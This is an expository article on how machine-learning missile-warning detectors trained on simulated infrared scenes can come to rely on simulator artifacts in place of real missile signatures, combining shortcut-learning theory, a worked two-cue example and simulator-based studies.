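# Missile detection models that learn simulator artifacts instead of real missile signatures

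## Why missile detectors are trained on simulated attacks

A missile warning system is a network of sensors, computers and human operators that detects missile launches and reports them to commanders and political leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first ones during the Cold War to warn of a nuclear attack. Much of the work is deciding whether something bright or moving that a sensor has registered is a missile. Engineers increasingly want classifiers, which are programs that assign an input to one of several categories, to make some of these decisions. The classifiers discussed here learn to do this from examples with known answers.

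No country has ever launched a mass nuclear missile strike, so engineers have to generate most of the attack scenes on a computer. A classifier trained on these scenes may learn the missile's signature, which is the pattern a missile produces in a sensor, such as the infrared light of its exhaust or its radar echo over time. It may also learn a simulator artifact, a pattern that comes from how engineers produced the data and that is missing or different in real data. The classifier can use either one to answer correctly as long as the scenes come from the simulator.

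### How a warning system detects an attack

A long-range ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight, and its hot exhaust emits strong infrared light. Telescopes on satellites in high orbits detect this light. The American Defense Support Program launched its first warning satellite in 1970, and the Space Force retired the last two in September 2026, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026). The program's successor, the Space-Based Infrared System, has satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, and more sensors in elongated orbits.

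When the engines burn out, the satellites lose their brightest signal. Ground radars detect the objects some minutes later, once they rise above the radar's horizon. According to *Upgraded Early Warning Radar (UEWR)*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, these radars can begin to sort threatening objects from harmless ones, which leaves fewer for more precise radars to examine.

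American procedure relies on both infrared and radar sensors, a practice officers call dual phenomenology, because the same thing is unlikely to cause errors in both at once. The fullest public account is Hayes (2026), *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, which is based on a redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces. Newer rules may have replaced it. The instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch from background such as aurora and solar glare. Discrimination means working out whether the launch threatens the United States or its allies, and notification means sending the result to command centres.

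A missile detector can miss a real launch or raise a false alarm when there is none. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) recounts a Soviet false alarm in September 1983, when the warning system reported sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. Operators can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, by changing how readily the system reports a launch, but Strategic Command concedes in the instruction that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

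Missiles aimed at troops in a region arrive quickly, so regional commanders accept more false reports in exchange for faster warning. For an attack on North America, however, the instruction requires unambiguous warning. A classifier good enough for regional warning could therefore be unfit for strategic warning. This matters because much of the recent real launch data comes from regional wars.

Even strategic warning leaves little time to reconsider. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) explains that American planners have assumed a 30-minute window, and that the launch sequence for a retaliatory strike takes at least five of those minutes. That leaves at most 25 minutes for detection, assessment, the call to the president and the decision.

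### What a learned classifier would add

Older warning software follows rules written by its developers. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) describes rule-based early-warning software that identifies a launch and its trajectory, then passes the result to human operators for validation. The software might report a launch when a point of light stays above a set brightness for five frames in a row and moves along a path that a rocket could fly. Anyone with access can inspect such a rule, but it covers only what its developers foresaw, and a brightness threshold high enough to ignore sunlit clouds will also ignore a dim missile.

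Engineers build a learned classifier by giving it many examples labelled with the right answer, instead of writing its rules by hand. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The program can then combine weak cues (how fast a point brightens, how its light spreads over neighbouring pixels, how it moves) in ways no one would have thought to write down. Falcone (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture*, thought one of the more natural near-term uses was to identify false-positive sensor data and so avert a crisis set off by the technology itself. Messmer, writing for the London institute Chatham House, says faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate.

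It is hard to establish how much machine learning the American warning system already uses. On September 23, 2025, the Space Force accepted new ground software for its warning satellites under the FORGE program. The software's developer, SciTec (2025), advertised "AI/ML throughout the stack" and a dramatic increase in sensitivity. Space Operations Command, the Space Force organisation whose squadron uses the software, announced the same delivery without mentioning AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), published that month, still describes warning systems as rule-based. However, it takes that statement from a SIPRI paper published a year earlier, so the statement is not evidence about the new software. Learned components probably do some of the processing now, but SciTec does not specify whether any of them decides that an event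 is a missile.

Officials have been clearer about their intentions. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or executing a presidential decision on nuclear use (quoted in Hays, 2026, *On the Precipice*). A later commander, Correll, has said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for sensing, analysis and command will hold a "profound, possibly existential advantage" (GovCIO Media, *Stratcom Commander*). In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies for software that fuses radar, satellite and intelligence data on space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and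 missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the software should show results within five seconds and issue alerts with confidence scores, for use by analysts or by "automated workflows".

In a 2025 defence law that Hays cites, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The law names the functioning of weapons, the validation of orders and the human actions needed to carry them out, but not the training data for warning software. Human oversight also doesn't help much if the person sees only the classifier's result. Falcone and colleagues build their article around a fictional sergeant in 2028 who used to check each warning against the raw sensor output, but whose new system no longer displays it.

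### Real launches are plentiful, real attacks are not

In July 2025, the commanding general of the unit that runs the missile warning satellites said it had tracked thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years, Grim reports in *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians*. Some came from regional wars, including more than 500 Iranian missiles and other attack vehicles. Test launches and space launches add more. The old Defense Support Program satellites also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions, which are useful examples of non-missile events.

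Real launches do not closely resemble a mass nuclear attack. They typically come one at a time, although salvos have grown since Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at a base in Iraq in January 2020, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*. A large nuclear strike might involve hundreds of long-range missiles launched within minutes from silo fields and submarines. Some of those missiles might never have flown in view of the satellites, and the attacker would have strong reason to interfere with the sensors. Short-range rockets used in regional wars burn for less time and give off less light than intercontinental missiles. The larger missiles are tested, but one at a time and often on a schedule announced in advance. Messmer also points out that peacetime data differ from crisis data, and that little data from nuclear crises exists.

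Falcone and colleagues argued in June 2023 that launches are too infrequent to train a warning system on, so developers will generate the data by simulation. Good simulated data require good intelligence about an adversary's missiles. Intelligence is fallible, its errors will bias the classifier, and there may be too few real events to reveal the bias. Their example is a system overtrained on known Russian and Chinese missiles that misclassifies a new North Korean one. They also warn that because attacks almost never happen, a classifier will correctly report "no attack" day after day, and its operators will come to think it more accurate than it is.

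Their article is a policy commentary with no experiment, and its premise that missile launches are rare needs narrowing. Missile launches are not rare by the Space Force's own count, but launches of the kind that strategic warning exists to catch are rare or absent. The argument also addresses only the danger of wrong information going into the simulator. A simulator with perfect intelligence about every missile would still draw its scenes in some particular way, and a classifier could learn that instead of the missiles' real signatures.

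The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports similar shortages. When the Air Force tested an upgrade of its infrared warning system in 2019, the test team used both real events and simulations that officials had accredited, or approved for the purpose. DOT&E noted that the Air Force could not emulate some emerging threats. For missile defence, which shares the warning satellites and radars, DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, covering fiscal year 2025, finds that adversaries develop missiles faster than the testers can model them, and that independent accreditation of the simulations still has significant gaps. In spring 2025 the Space Force used simulation to test an object-classification upgrade to the early-warning radar at Clear, Alaska. Live tests alone could not make up for these shortages because, as DOT&E also notes, range safety, security, cost and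 logistics limit them.

### How a simulator builds an infrared scene

Infrared scene simulators, such as ASSET from the Air Force Institute of Technology, compute frame by frame what a satellite's detector would have recorded. They start with a model of the missile's exhaust plume, which gives its radiant intensity *I*, the power it emits per unit of solid angle, at each moment of the flight and in each wavelength band. The intensity changes as the missile climbs and the exhaust spreads into thinner air, and it drops between one stage burning out and the next igniting. For a foreign missile, the propellant, thrust and staging used in this model come largely from intelligence, and the concern of Falcone and colleagues applies to these inputs.

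The atmosphere then takes its share. Water vapour and carbon dioxide make up much of the exhaust, and the same gases in the air absorb light at many of the wavelengths at which the exhaust emits. A missile near the ground therefore looks fainter from space than the same plume would higher up. If τ is the fraction of light that gets through and *R* is the distance, the irradiance (power per unit area) arriving at the telescope is

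*E* = *I* × τ / *R*²

Distance greatly weakens the signal. A source emitting one million watts per steradian (the unit of solid angle) would deliver less than a billionth of a watt to each square metre at geosynchronous distance, even with no air in between.

The simulator also needs a background. Everything in the image that is not the target counts as clutter, whether cloud, ground or sea, and the simulator either computes it from physical models or borrows it from real satellite pictures. Next, the simulated optics spread each point of light into a small blur, and the simulated detector converts light into electrons and adds noise. How well the missile stands out is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). For a single pixel it is approximately

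SNR = *S* / √(*S* + *B* + *D* + *r*²)

where *S* is the number of electrons due to the missile, *B* the number due to the background, *D* the number that the detector produces by its own heat, and *r* the typical error, in electrons, in reading the pixel out. Take invented round numbers: *S* = 1,000, *B* = 8,500, *D* = 100 and *r* = 20. The sum under the root is 10,000, its root is 100, and the SNR is 10. The formula treats the background as a steady glow that software can subtract. Cloud edges are nothing like a steady glow, so a missile at a given SNR can be much harder to find over broken cloud than over clear ocean.

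Satellites also vibrate and drift. The simulator imitates this by shifting the whole scene slightly from frame to frame, which makes stationary cloud edges flicker as they cross from one pixel to the next. Finally, because the simulator put the missile into the scene, it can automatically label the exact pixels and frames that contain it, without error. Analysts who label real recordings have to infer where the missile is, sometimes from the same faint data the detector receives. Automatic, exact labels are a large part of the appeal of simulation, apart from the shortage of real attacks.

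### Artifacts, shortcuts and the held-out test

Every step above simplifies something, and a simplification that leaves a regular trace in the data is a simulator artifact. These artifacts fall into three kinds, depending on where they arise.

A rendering regularity is a pattern in how the simulator draws a scene. For example, it might draw every missile as the same round blur, centred exactly on a pixel. A real missile often falls between pixels, and real optics smear its light unevenly across the field of view. A classifier that relies on the round blur would detect every simulated missile but could miss a real one.

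Simulators often idealize sensor noise by drawing a random number for each pixel in each frame, independently of all the others. Real detectors also have stripes, flashes from charged particles, and pixels that flicker for seconds at a time. In the simulated data, only a missile can keep a pixel bright for several frames, so a model trained on that data may mistake a bad pixel on the real sensor for a missile and raise a false alarm.

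Scenario conventions come from the people who script the events. If every attack in the training set has 200 launches within five minutes, and every harmless scene has at most one, a classifier can separate the two by counting launches. That classifier would miss an attack that opened with three missiles, even if the physics of every simulated plume were flawless.

An artifact does harm when it becomes a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not under the conditions of use. The usual check on a classifier is a held-out test, which scores it on examples that were not used in training but come from the same source. Engineers with 100,000 labelled scenes, for example, might train on 80,000 and test on the other 20,000. This exposes a classifier that has merely memorized its training scenes, but it is poorly suited to catching shortcuts. The round blur appears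 as reliably in the held-out scenes as in the training scenes, so a classifier that responds only to the blur could label all 20,000 correctly. More simulated scenes from the same program would not help.

A poor result on real data does not prove that a classifier relies on simulator artifacts, since it may fail for many other reasons, including an incorrect plume model. A classifier relies on an artifact if its output changes when the artifact changes and the signature stays the same. Testing this requires access to the classifier and to the simulator or its data, which outsiders rarely get for a warning system. The full evaluation of the 2019 satellite test is classified, and SciTec's announcement does not describe the data behind its software. Evidence on artifact reliance therefore comes from related sensors and tasks, such as missile-warning models that researchers built and tested inside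 a simulator, infrared target detectors, and radar classifiers of military vehicles. The infrared and radar work is relevant to the extent that its sensors and its shortage of labelled data resemble those of the warning satellites, and a ground vehicle in a radar image is quite different from a rocket plume viewed from 36,000 kilometres.

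## Why a classifier can prefer a simulator's artifacts to the missile's signature

Training only matches a classifier's answers to the labels, so it does not favour a missile's exhaust over the simulator's round blur if both predict the labels equally well. Theorists have worked out when a classifier will use a cue like the blur, and whether more training data would change that. They work with toy data and ordinary photographs, not missile sensors, but their arguments depend on how cues relate to labels and very little on what the cues depict.

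### Rules that pass the same test

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups the rules a neural network can learn by the tests they pass. Shortcuts and the intended rule both pass the held-out test, so telling them apart requires data made in a different way.

Researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around. At least three rules would have worked on the original layout, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, could not have used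 position, but it could still have counted pixels.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token in the image, and to predict pneumonia based on how common it was there. Missile engineers could recreate this problem by generating all their launch scenes in a simulator and taking most of their harmless scenes from real satellite recordings, because the classifier could then do well on that data just by recognizing the simulator.

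### Predictivity and availability

When several rules would work, the one a network learns depends partly on how easily it can extract the cue each rule uses. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is the probability that the cue alone gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

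One study trained networks on artificial data sets in which each example was a list of 100 numbers with two cues mixed into it. The core cue, which represented what the network ought to learn, predicted the label 90% of the time. Multiplying the other cue by a constant made it easier for the network to pick up but no more informative. When both cues predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one, and with enough amplification they relied on it even when it was the worse predictor. The effect was stronger in deeper networks. Purely linear networks showed little of it, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

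The same thing happened with images that each contained a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two cues. A standard 18-layer image network relied too much on the circle when the circle was larger, even if the square was the better predictor. This matters for infrared scenes because a missile seen from geosynchronous orbit covers few pixels, while simulated clouds and sensor noise fill the frame. Any slight difference in how the simulator draws the backgrounds of launch scenes and harmless scenes would probably be easy for a classifier to pick up.

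Hermann and colleagues define shortcut bias as

shortcut bias = reliance of the trained network − reliance of the optimal classifier

A classifier's reliance on a shortcut cue can be measured by giving it a grid of cue values, including combinations in which the shortcut and core cues disagree, and comparing how often its answers follow each cue. The optimal classifier, meaning the one that makes the fewest errors on data like the training data, may itself rely on the shortcut.

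### A launch detector with two cues

Suppose a detector reduces each scene to two numbers. The signature cue *s* measures something real, such as how a point of light brightens as the missile climbs. The artifact cue *a* measures something the simulator adds, such as the roundness of the blur. In simulated scenes with a launch, *s* averages +1 and *a* averages +2. Without a launch, they average −1 and −2. The cues vary independently around these averages, each following a normal distribution with variance 1, and half the scenes contain a launch.

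The optimal detector weights each cue by how strongly it separates the two classes. If a cue has class averages of +*m* and −*m* and currently reads *x*, the logarithm of the odds in favour of a launch is 2*mx*. Adding the two cues gives 2*s* + 4*a*, so the detector should report a launch whenever

score = *s* + 2*a*

is above zero. In launch scenes the score averages 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Its variance is 1 + 4 = 5, which makes its standard deviation √5, or about 2.24. Zero therefore lies 5/√5 = 2.24 standard deviations below the average, and 98.7% of a bell curve lies above that point. By symmetry the detector is also right about 98.7% of scenes without a launch.

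A detector that used only the missile's signature would score 84.1%. One that ignored the missile and used only the simulator's artifacts would score 97.7%, one percentage point below the best possible detector.

On a real sensor the artifact no longer depends on whether there is a launch. The signature cue behaves exactly as it did in the simulator, and the detector still applies the rule it learned there. The results depend on what the artifact cue happens to read:

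| Artifact cue | Launches detected | False alarms in scenes without a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the class, as in the simulator | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| Averages 0 | 67.3% | 32.7% |
| Averages −2, which means "no launch" | 9.0% | 1.3% |
| Averages +2, which means "launch" | 98.7% | 91.0% |

When the artifact cue averages −2, for example, the score for a real launch averages 1 − 4 = −3, which is 1.34 standard deviations below the threshold of zero. A detector that used only the signature would catch 84.1% of launches with a 15.9% false alarm rate in every row.

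The detector is optimal for the simulated data, and it uses the artifact because the artifact is informative in those data. On a grid that extends to three times each class average, its classifications match the sign of the artifact cue at 94% of the points and the sign of the signature cue at 56%. On Hermann and colleagues' scale from −1 to 1, that is a reliance of 0.75. They define shortcut bias as reliance beyond that of an optimal classifier, so this detector's shortcut bias is exactly zero. A low shortcut bias means that a network relies on the artifact about as much as is optimal for the simulated data, which is little evidence that it will be safe in the field.

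The last two rows of the table show two failures, and operators would quickly notice only one. They would abandon a detector on its first day if it raised an alarm in 91% of empty scenes. If the artifact cue indicates "no launch", however, the detector misses 91% of launches while its false-alarm rate is 1.3%, exactly what the simulated test predicted, so only real launches would reveal the fault. Missed launches are also the failure to expect when the artifact marks simulated missiles, as a round blur does, because real sensor images lack the mark and every real launch then resembles a harmless scene. An artifact that marks the harmless scenes, such as a texture in rendered clouds, would cause false alarms.

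Resetting the threshold would not repair the detector. If the artifact cue averages −2, the best new threshold is −4, which gives 67.3% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for the signature alone, because the score still gives double weight to random variation in the artifact. In practice, engineers would set the threshold well above zero, since the 1.3% false alarm rate at zero is far too high for a system that examines scenes all day, and the detector would then miss more missiles.

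### Detectors with equal scores

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe failures like the two-cue detector's as structural. A detector needs the artifact to get the best simulated score, so every successful training run produces the same defect. They contrast this with underspecification, in which a training process can return many different classifiers with equally good held-out scores.

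Suppose the signature and the artifact were both perfectly reliable cues in the simulated data. A detector that used either one, or any mixture of them, would score 100% on that data. Chance details, such as the network's random starting weights, would then determine which cues the detector learned to use.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same 50-layer image network 50 times, changing only the random seed. All 50 versions scored close to 75.9% on ordinary held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A version's ordinary score barely predicted its score on the altered pictures. They also trained ten versions of a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease. The versions differed more in accuracy on a camera type missing from the training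 data than on the standard test. Two versions were equally well calibrated on the four familiar camera types, meaning that their confidence matched their results equally well, but their calibration differed on the new one.

A real satellite's camera is unfamiliar to a detector trained in simulation, and infrared target detectors differ from one training run to the next on real images. Choosing among several trained detectors by simulated score would therefore be a poor way to find one that uses the missile's signature. A successful field test of one version would also be weak evidence that the next version works if engineers retrain the network for a software update and check it only on simulated scenes.

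### How training settles on the easier cue

In the two-cue detector, the artifact is the better predictor. Much of the theory published in 2025 and 2026 deals with artifacts that classifiers prefer even though they predict less well than the signature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which adjusts a network after each batch of examples. In the paper's model, each example is a long list of entries, each +1 or −1. The true label depends on whether the first two entries have the same sign, and neither entry alone predicts it. The third entry is a shortcut that agrees with the label in all but a small fraction λ of the examples.

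The first two entries together always give the right answer, but LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ is small enough, the network ends up following the third entry, even with enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. Its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on the rest. The connections that respond to the shortcut grow exponentially from the start, while training initially strengthens the connections for the true rule much more weakly. Once the network classifies nearly every example correctly by a wide margin, little error remains to drive further learning, so the network does not learn the true rule.

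In simulations with a larger λ, the network learned the true rule, although some of its units still responded to the shortcut. For a missile detector, λ is the share of simulated scenes in which the artifact points to the wrong answer. If every simulated launch has a round blur and no harmless scene does, λ is zero.

Ordinary tuning may also push a detector toward simulator artifacts. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear models in which the true answer depends only on a core cue, plus random error, and a spurious cue is merely correlated with the core cue. Engineers usually add regularization, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small, because it often lowers the error on held-out data. Without the penalty, the model's average reliance on the spurious cue is zero. The paper proves that the penalty with the lowest held-out error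 falls in a range where this reliance is positive and increases with the penalty. If this carries over to larger networks, a team that tunes its detector for the best simulated score also makes it rely somewhat on the artifact, even where the artifact adds nothing to what the signature already reveals.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, qualify the finding that linear networks are nearly free of shortcut bias. Hermann and colleagues had varied how strongly a cue appeared in each example. Lim and colleagues varied how many examples carried it, and they show that even linear networks learn the majority's cue faster and give it more weight after training. The effect can persist when researchers curb the network's tendency to push its answers towards extreme confidence, a tendency that earlier work had named as a main cause of shortcuts. A scenario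 convention shared by most simulated attacks, such as 200 launches within five minutes, is such a cue.

Batch size seems to matter as well. In the mathematical model in Li, Gai and Zhang's *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), training on all the examples at once favours the shortcut, while training on small random batches favours the core cue. Smaller batches also reduced shortcut bias in their experiments with coloured digits. Adding random noise to the images increased it, which is a concern for detectors of faint targets. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, which appears to conflict with the result on batches, does not cover the small batches that helped Li and colleagues, because it requires batches with many more examples than each example has entries. Li and colleagues assume that the network contains separate parts for the two cues.

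Other researchers dispute that a preference for easy cues is inevitable. In 2020 Shah and colleagues trained networks on collages that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph. One class always showed a zero and a car, and the other a one and a truck. The networks relied entirely on the digit, and larger networks or combinations of several networks did no better. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to this task and reports that networks do generally attend to the photograph when the analysis keeps only the top-ranked components of what they have learned. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes changing the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input. One change steered networks towards the photograph and another towards the digit, but with enough training the networks came to rely mainly on the simple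 cues again.

These results do not settle how strongly a network favours an easy cue over a better one. Engineers may learn to control that preference, but this would help little with a detector like the two-cue one, because its artifact is the better predictor in the simulated data. Even a network with no preference for easy cues would give the artifact twice the weight of the signature.

### More scenes from the same simulator

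The two-cue figures already assume unlimited data. The 98.7% is for an ideal detector that knows the exact distribution of both cues. Extra scenes can only bring a trained detector closer to the ideal detector's rule, which uses the artifact.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a more general account, in which training resembles a search for the shortest description of the labels. The cost of a rule in bits is

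cost = *L* + *N* × *D*

where *L* is the length of the rule itself, *N* the number of examples and *D* the extra bits per example needed to correct its imperfect predictions. With little data *L* dominates and the simplest rule is cheapest. With a lot of data *D* dominates, and the cheapest rule is the one that predicts best.

In an example with invented numbers, a detector could learn any of three rules. A crude shortcut has *L* = 1,000 and *D* = 0.10, a rule based on the signature has *L* = 5,000 and *D* = 0.02, and a rule that combines the signature with a subtle artifact has *L* = 9,000 and *D* = 0. The best rule for *n* scenes is the one with the lowest *L* + *nD*. That is the crude shortcut up to 50,000 scenes, the signature rule from there to 200,000, and the combined rule beyond that. More data therefore helps when it moves the detector from the shortcut to the signature rule, but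 does harm when it leads the detector to learn the artifact as well.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits that carried a misleading colour and a complicated watermark. With more training data, their networks relied on different cues, in the order the theory predicted. If an artifact is both simpler and more predictive than the signature, as in the two-cue detector, the theory predicts that no amount of data will lead a network to learn the signature rule.

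Experiments with rendered images show the same limit. Tang and Jia (2023), in *A New Benchmark*, rendered ten kinds of everyday object with random textures, lighting, camera positions and backgrounds. They doubled the training set repeatedly, up to 12.8 million images, until their network's score on new rendered images was nearly perfect. The gains on real photographs were smaller and had almost vanished by the last few doublings. In a related comparison, replacing a fixed set of 120,000 images with a constant supply of new ones raised the score on rendered images from 87.6% to 98.2%, but raised the score on real photographs only from 23.4% to 25.0%.

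The right kind of variation in simulated scenes can help. Geirhos and colleagues note that robots trained in simulation cope much better with the real world when the simulator varies colours, textures and lighting. If engineers randomized the artifact cue so that it was unrelated to launches, the optimal two-cue detector would ignore it and score 84.1% both in the simulator and on the real sensor. Its score on the simulated test would be 14.6 points lower than before, so a team that judged detectors by that test would reject the improvement.

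### Artifact reliance and missing coverage

A detector that doesn't rely on artifacts can still fail if intelligence about a missile is wrong or missing. If an adversary built a missile so dim that the signature cue averaged 0 in its launches instead of +1, the detector that uses only that cue would catch 50% of those launches. Removing artifacts from the simulator would not help, but adding dim missiles to the training scenes might.

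Some formal definitions of a shortcut do not separate this fault from artifact reliance. Li and colleagues prove that any classifier with some right and some wrong answers has at least one shortcut relative to the core cue. Their definition of a feature is broad enough to include a classifier's own pattern of answers, so the theorem also covers a detector that was just never trained on the dim missile. Bombari and Mondelli's measure is more useful here. They keep the spurious cue from one example, replace the core cue with one from an unrelated example, and check whether the model's output still follows the original label. An auditor could test the two-cue detector the same way by swapping blurs between scenes.

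Tang and Jia tested this by removing the backgrounds from their rendered images. A network trained on the fixed set without image distortion lost nine points, so it had relied on the background to some degree. Another network, trained on fresh images with strong random cropping and colour changes, scored 96.3% with backgrounds and 96.5% without, but only 42.8% on real photographs. Reliance on the background cannot explain that gap. It could come from other regularities in the rendering, such as the lighting, or from real objects unlike any in the rendered set, but the test does not show which.

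The two faults can also occur together, and then the detector's reliance on artifacts hides the gap in its coverage. Suppose the engineers learn of the dim missile and add it to their simulated test, drawn with the usual round blur. The two-cue detector's score for these launches averages 0 + 4 = 4, and the detector catches 96% of them. The engineers would conclude that it can detect the dim missile, but nearly all of that result comes from the blur.

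## Missile-warning studies that train and test in the same simulator

Real missile-warning recordings are mostly secret, so researchers who publish on learned missile detectors usually train and test them on scenes they generate with the same simulator. These studies show that networks can learn to find or identify simulated missiles, but not which cues the networks use.

### The simulator and the case for using it

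Two of the studies closest to missile warning use ASSET, the infrared scene simulator from the Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT). *Development and validation of the AFIT scene and sensor emulator for testing* (Young, Steward and Gross, 2017) describes it as a physics-based model whose data have realistic brightness, noise and sensor artifacts. These sensor artifacts are flaws of real detectors that ASSET imitates on purpose, unlike the simulator artifacts discussed here. AFIT offers the program for work that needs a lot of data and exact knowledge of what each scene contains, which is impractical to get from real sensors. Only US government agencies and their contractors can get it, so most outside researchers cannot repeat a published test with one setting changed.

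Stumpp, Byrne and George (2023) make the fullest case for simulation in *Point-Source Target Detection and Localization in Single-Frame Infrared Imagery*. A widely used public dataset of real infrared images of small targets had only 427 images, and its hand-made labels contained errors. The targets in existing datasets were too large, and the backgrounds were unlike those in warning-satellite images. With the ASSET simulator, the team could generate 700,000 frames, calculate which pixels each target lit up, and control how hard each target was to see.

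This is a good argument for using simulation to compare detectors, because wrong labels could put them in the wrong order. It is a weaker argument for using simulation to predict a detector's performance on a satellite, because the prediction depends on how closely ASSET matches the real sensor. Researchers were still improving the match in 2023, when Menezes, Coughlin and colleagues reported in *Modeling EO/IR systems with ASSET* that images recorded in many narrow wavelength bands could make the simulated brightness more accurate. They didn't have enough accurate data of this kind, so they developed machine learning methods to supply it. Backgrounds produced with a learned model may be more accurate on average but still contain new regularities.

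### Finding a moving point

In the AFIT master's thesis *Unresolved Object Detection Using Synthetic Data Generation and Artificial Neural Networks*, Sinn (2019) trained networks to find objects too small to have a visible shape in satellite video simulated with ASSET. The objects were generic moving points with no model of a missile's exhaust. ASSET had 182 adjustable scenario settings at the time, and Sinn began with a deliberately easy version of the problem.

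In this first phase, each scene had 16 frames of 32 by 32 pixels. A single object crossed it at about 1.21 pixels per frame, in a straight or slightly curved line, and its signal was well above the noise. Every scene had the same background. Sinn generated 6,000 scenes and kept the 2,786 in which the object stayed in view throughout, using 2,228 for training and 558 for testing. The network predicted the object's position in every frame. Its median error, measured as the sum of the average horizontal and vertical errors, was 0.31 pixels, compared with 9.95 for always guessing the centre.

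Guessing the centre is a weak baseline. Since the objects were bright and the background never changed, a simple program that subtracted the background and picked the brightest remaining pixel might also have done well. Sinn did not compare the network with a traditional detection algorithm, but suggested doing so in future work.

In the harder second phase, scenes had 32 frames and could contain several objects or none, and objects could enter or leave the picture. The network had to mark every pixel as object or background. Sinn cropped a different background for each scene from one source image and randomized the time of day, season, temperature and satellite longitude. To make the task easier, Sinn labelled a block of nine pixels around each object as part of it.

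Accuracy is misleading here because nearly all the pixels are background. One network reached 93.5% accuracy by marking essentially everything as background. Sinn therefore used the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how precision and recall trade off as the threshold for marking a pixel changes. Precision is the share of marked pixels that belong to an object, and recall is the share of object pixels that the network marks. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores roughly the share of object pixels in the data.

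| Scenes used for training and testing | What the network processed | Precision-recall area | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 scenes, up to 10 objects, SNR 20 | One frame at a time | 0.553 | about 0.065 |
| 500 scenes, up to 10 objects, SNR 20 | All 32 frames together | 0.900 | about 0.065 |
| 500 scenes, up to 10 objects, SNR 10 | All 32 frames together | 0.083 | about 0.065 |
| 3,000 scenes, up to 5 objects, SNR 20 | All 32 frames together | 0.878 | about 0.017 |
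| 600 scenes, up to 5 objects, SNR 20 | All 32 frames together | 0.027 | about 0.017 |

The network that processed all the frames together did much better than the one that processed them one at a time, so it must have used some information about how the scene changed over time. Testing in the same simulator can't reveal a shortcut, but it did reveal a weakness with dim objects. At SNR 10, the network barely beat random guessing. Sinn trained a new network for each experiment and did not tune the SNR 10 network, so this result doesn't show how the successful SNR 20 network would handle dimmer objects. It is still a serious limit, because Sinn expected real video to contain objects with an SNR below 5.

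More scenes raised the score from 0.027 to 0.878 when objects were sparse. However, the test scenes came from the same simulator, and Tang and Jia's similar gains on rendered images carried over only partly to real photographs.

### Regularities the networks could have used

A network in the first phase could have memorized the single background and reported whatever differed from it. That rule would fail if the satellite pointed somewhere else. Every scene contained exactly one object, so the network never had to detect whether a scene was empty. Because the object moved at a nearly constant speed and never left the picture, its position in a few frames largely determined its position in the rest.

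The second phase removed some of these regularities but kept others. Objects had constant acceleration and never turned back. All objects in a data set had similar speeds and the same SNR, whereas a real missile's brightness varies in flight. Sinn set clouds and other atmospheric effects so that they would not influence detection. Probably little else in the scenes moved like an object, so a network could have learned to treat any steady movement as a target. Drifting cloud edges might then cause false alarms on a real sensor. Sinn also modelled only one generic sensor, so a network could have adapted to its particular noise.

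The backgrounds were less varied than their number suggests. An appendix to the thesis lists settings for 40 scenes, with aim points between about −100 and 94 in each direction. If these values are in pixels, only about 50 crops fit without overlapping, so most test scenes would share part of their background with training scenes. All 40 scenes fall between 9:00 and 15:30 Universal Time, and the satellite longitudes are within 45 degrees of Greenwich, so it was probably daytime below the satellite in all of them. A network trained only on daytime scenes may fail at night, but that would be a gap in training coverage rather than reliance on simulator artifacts.

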